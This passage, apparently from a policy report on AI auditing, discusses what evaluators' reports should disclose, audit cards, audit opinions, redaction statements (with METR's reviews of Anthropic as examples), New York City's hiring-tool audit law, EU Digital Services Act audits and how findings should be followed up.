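The number of assessors is another limit. Six people could have been more than a quarter of METR's staff in January 2026, and sending six to each of the White House accord's six signatories would take 36 people. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and to broader access for independent researchers, partly because it can't meet every need for oversight.

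The work also takes up company staff's time, often that of the safety researchers whose work the evaluators want to see improve. OpenAI's employees answered questions and collected data while their own investigation was still under way. GovAI suggests standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to help the evaluators. A liaison saves time, but evaluators should still be able to approach other employees directly, or the liaison will end up choosing whom they meet.

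Bank and nuclear inspectors can enter without the company's permission. US law lets federal examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Nuclear plants must give resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, and must not warn staff that an inspector has arrived. A plant that turned an inspector away would break federal rules, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would face bad publicity and perhaps a contract dispute if it asked its evaluators to leave.

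## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report, not the evidence behind it. A finding of "no serious problems" could come from three days of querying an old version of a model or from three months in the company's offices, and a good report lets readers tell which. Someone also has to act on the findings, and the audits that New York City and the European Union already require show how easily that fails to happen.

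### What a report should state

Suppose an auditor has checked whether the hospital with the sepsis model followed its release rule over the past year. The hospital uses several AI tools and released 40 new versions of them in that time. The first page of the auditor's report could contain these entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did every version pass its required tests, or have a signed waiver, before going live? |
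| Standard | The hospital's release policy, version 7 |
| Systems | All 40 versions in the IT department's change log, listed in an appendix |
| Dates | Records from January to October; audit work from 2 to 27 November |
| Access given | Test results, approvals, the waiver register and the change log; private interviews with six staff |
| Access refused | The clinical safety director's emails; the hospital gave no reason |
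| Methods | Matched every version to its tests and waivers; repeated five tests |
| Funding | A fixed fee from the hospital; the auditor does no other work for it |
| Edits by the hospital | Saw a draft for one week and corrected two dates; had no power to change the conclusions |
| Confidence | High for versions in the change log; low for any change made outside it |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the release policy changes |

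A company has more reason to leave out the entry on refused access than any other. METR disclosed such a case in its November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so nobody outside would have known about the check if METR had reported only its finished work. Readers also need to know what the evaluators did not try. Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

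METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but outsiders can check this only if the report covers shareholdings.

A statement of confidence should mention any disagreement within the team. Brinsa reports that METR's staff were not unanimous that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report should also explain how much weight the team gave each piece of evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but a reader who saw the number without that warning could easily mistake it for the main finding.

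### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard checklist for this kind of information. An audit card can be a separate document or part of an existing report. It has nine parts, which the researchers drew from 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and early 2025. For each part, a report got 2 points for thorough coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for leaving it out.

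| Part of the card | What the report should give | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review | Independent checks, and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 |
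| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the test to predict real behaviour | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The reports were best at describing the test and worst at describing the conditions under which people ran it. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, and none did so thoroughly. Only three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those mostly discussed the people hired for comparison with the AI, not the evaluators. No report stated when its findings would expire. Practice varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents receiving average scores between 0.56 and 1.44. Three METR reports from this period scored zero on integrity, so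 METR's recent disclosures are a clear improvement.

The scores measure only how much a report discloses. An evaluator who had no outside review would get full marks for that part by saying so and explaining why. The scale is also crude, and nobody checked whether the disclosures were true. Staufer and colleagues accept that filling in the card would take time from evaluators who already have too little, which is a real burden for a small organisation working to a launch date. But most of the missing facts, such as who paid and how many days the work took, would fit in a few lines.

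Rules and company policies did little to encourage fuller reports. Only eight of the 21 the researchers examined required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two did so for access and resources. The interviews suggest another reason for the gaps. Other evaluators read these reports closely, while policymakers tend to skim them, so report writers address technical readers and may assume that technical detail is enough to show quality.

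### Four kinds of audit opinion

Financial auditors report their findings as one of four opinions. They first decide whether they got enough evidence. If they did, they decide whether the accounts contain errors that matter, and whether those errors are confined to one area or affect the whole. The hospital audit could end in any of the four opinions.

| Opinion | When auditors give it | Example |
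|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ("clean") | The evidence is sufficient and supports the claim in all important respects | All 40 versions had passed their tests or had signed waivers |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a limited error, or a limited gap in the evidence | The hospital followed its rule except for version 4.2 of the sepsis model, which had no waiver |
| Adverse | The evidence is sufficient and shows that the claim is wrong in a widespread way | Fifteen versions went live after failing a test, without waivers |
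| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | The hospital refused to hand over the waiver register |

Two of these are easy to misread. An unqualified opinion here would show only that the hospital followed its release rule, not that its tools are safe, because the rule itself may be poor. A disclaimer is not a mild form of approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, generally refuses accounts that come with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, but an AI company that receives a disclaimer can usually carry on as before.

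AI auditors would also have to decide which errors are important enough to affect the opinion, based on the harm each could do as well as how many there are. One missing waiver in 40 might justify only a qualified opinion at a hospital where staff caught the mistake, but a single unapproved release of a model that can help people make biological weapons could justify an adverse one.

Reviews of risk reports should give one opinion on the conclusion and another on the argument for it, because a conclusion can be true even if the report doesn't support it well. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated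 any important field. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would have misjudged the quality of Anthropic's report.

### Redaction statements

METR begins its recent reports with a short statement about what the company could remove and whether the removals matter. The simplest case is the October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, in which Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic had made no redactions. They added that they had agreed to the review before Anthropic began to offer employee-like access, so readers should not assume they had that access.

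For the pilot with four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It would have "qualified" this statement if it had considered the redactions highly relevant. METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective, and that it had not qualified the statement even though the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. An unqualified statement therefore means that METR thinks the missing material would not change its conclusions.

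The November assessment needed a much stronger warning, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed, but METR says the report describes every one that mattered to its conclusions.

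Readers can learn from such a table what kind of evidence is missing, but not whether it would make them more or less worried. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case for rapid acceleration than it could publish. That is plausible, since a company would want to hide techniques that had sped up its work. But a rival would also benefit from knowing what was slowing Anthropic down, and evidence about bottlenecks could weaken that case. Readers can reasonably give some weight to METR's judgment, but they shouldn't treat the redactions as evidence for or against rapid acceleration.

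According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Evaluators could partly remedy this by stating two conclusions, one based only on the published evidence and one based on everything they saw. A large difference between the two would show how much readers were taking on trust, and would give a regulator that can demand the full version a good reason to do so.

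A document can also leave out a great deal without any visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a revision of its May review, notes that Anthropic had not asked for comment on specific redactions in that report. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Auditors should therefore list the unpublished evidence that a company's argument depends on, even if the company has redacted nothing.

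### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws on AI audits with a record long enough to judge. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit of them every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools.

The audit measures only how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check whether the tool works or how it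 treats older or disabled applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the city's definition. The definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, without having to explain this to anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt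 employer from one that is breaking the law.

Employers with unfavorable audit results have a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to them. The city could make this harder by requiring employers to file a short explanation for any scoring tool they consider exempt. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to document a similar decision.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. This is unsurprising, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have told them. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, about three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right department, so even people who wanted to complain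 could struggle to do so.

The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large for a few borderline judgments to explain. The comptroller recommended better handling of complaints and more active enforcement. Stricter enforcement would produce more published audits, but it would not fix the narrow scope that the Center for Democracy and Technology was still criticising in September 2026.

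### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from the recommender systems that choose what people see. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

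The European Commission names each platform that the rules cover so, unlike employers in New York, a company cannot quietly decide that the rules don't apply to it. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designations, and the EU's General Court ruled against both in 2025.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty and on the platform as a whole. If the auditor can't reach an opinion on something, the report must explain why, which amounts to a disclaimer. A negative opinion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with one late report can therefore receive the same overall grade as one that ignored most of the law, so readers learn little from the overall opinion and more from the opinions on individual duties.

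The DSA is stricter than New York's law about what must happen after an audit. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes and a timeframe for making them. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform must write a report explaining how it will carry them out, or why it refuses any of them and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full text.

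The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Many platforms received negative overall opinions. Some auditors declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the duties where compliance was most in doubt. These auditors may have been wise to avoid contradicting a regulator, but they could still have described their evidence.

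Researchers and campaigners have criticised the standards the auditors used. The DSA requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, without specifying how much risk may remain. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor its own benchmarks for judging compliance. If the auditor adopts them, two platforms can both receive positive opinions for meeting very different standards. An audit based on company documents will also tend to confirm that a platform held a risk meeting rather than measure whether its recommender system harms teenagers, because the meeting is easier to check.

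New York's auditors also depend on company data, since the employer or software supplier usually provides the figures behind the impact ratios. An auditor can calculate the ratios correctly and still not notice that applicants are missing from the data. In both systems, the audited company also normally chooses and pays the auditor. The most useful improvement would be for auditors to collect some evidence themselves, for example by submitting paired CVs or opening test accounts on a platform.

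The Commission has used its powers under the DSA, but it is hard to trace its main decisions to the audits. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, in part for the misleading design of its blue check marks and for obstructing researchers' access to data. Earlier that year, it made commitments by the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding. It had opened both investigations before the first audit reports were due. The audits may have helped officials, and may have pushed platforms to fix problems before anyone investigated. However, a company that receives a negative opinion faces no automatic penalty.

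### What should follow a finding

An audit finding should start a process with dates and named people. In the hospital's case, the auditor found that a director could approve a faulty model on condition that nurses made extra checks, without anyone having to confirm that they did. The follow-up could go like this:

1. The auditor rates how serious the finding is. If patients are in danger, the hospital stops using the model on the affected wards the same day.
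2. The hospital names one person to fix the problem, and agrees on a deadline with the auditor. Thirty days might suit a change to a form, while retraining a model could take several months.
3. The hospital changes the rule, so that each waiver names somebody who will inspect the ward charts every day.
4. The auditor tests the fix on new records. If nurses were still missing 5% of the checks, a random sample of 59 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one missed check.
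5. The auditor publishes the result. If the deadline passes without a fix, the auditor tells the hospital's board and then the regulator.

The fourth step is easy to skip because a new policy document can be mistaken for a solution. The document shows only that the hospital has written a rule, and it had also written one before the incident.

An auditor that updates its review should still publish the original finding. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR published both the original review and an updated one that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the company had first claimed and what it had agreed to change. Publishing only the updated version would have made Anthropic look more careful than it was.

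Under American securities law, a financial auditor that finds an illegal act materially affecting the accounts must report it to the board if senior managers fail to deal with it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its own report to the Commission, even if it resigns. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents. An AI auditor without a similar duty or protection may have to choose between breaking a confidentiality agreement and staying silent, so until the law requires such reports, contracts should allow them.

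The regulator then has to respond. It could publish a list of overdue findings, inspect the company, or impose fines, which can reach 3% of turnover for most breaches of the EU's AI Act. If it decides to do nothing, it should record why, so that somebody like New York's comptroller can later check whether the decision made sense.

Fixed deadlines do not work well for deciding when a system needs a new audit. New York's annual cycle allows an employer to update its hiring tool the day after an audit and rely on the old result for most of a year. Staufer and colleagues suggest that reports state in advance which changes would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training, new components or use in a new setting. A fuller list of triggers could include these:

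- The company replaces the model or retrains it substantially.
- It gives the system a new tool or wider permissions, or removes a safeguard.
- It starts using the system for a new task or a different group of people.
- Failure rates in real use rise above the range the auditor reported.
- An incident contradicts one of the auditor's findings.

A frontier developer might make one of these changes every week, and nobody could carry out a full audit each time. The auditor can often repeat only the part of the audit that the change affects. If the developer adds a new tool, for instance, the auditor would recheck permissions and monitoring but not how the company chose its training data. Auditors could also approve some changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for AI medical devices. The maker of a device describes the changes it plans, how it will test them and what results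 they must achieve. It can then update the device within those limits without applying again. The hospital's auditor could approve alarm thresholds between 0.35 and 0.55 in this way, provided the hospital repeats its tests, counts false alarms and keeps the results.

The company should not be the only judge of whether a change is large enough to matter, or it will have the same discretion that New York's employers have over whether they need an audit. It could instead send the auditor a monthly log of every change, marking the ones it considers minor. The auditor would then examine a random sample of the changes marked minor.
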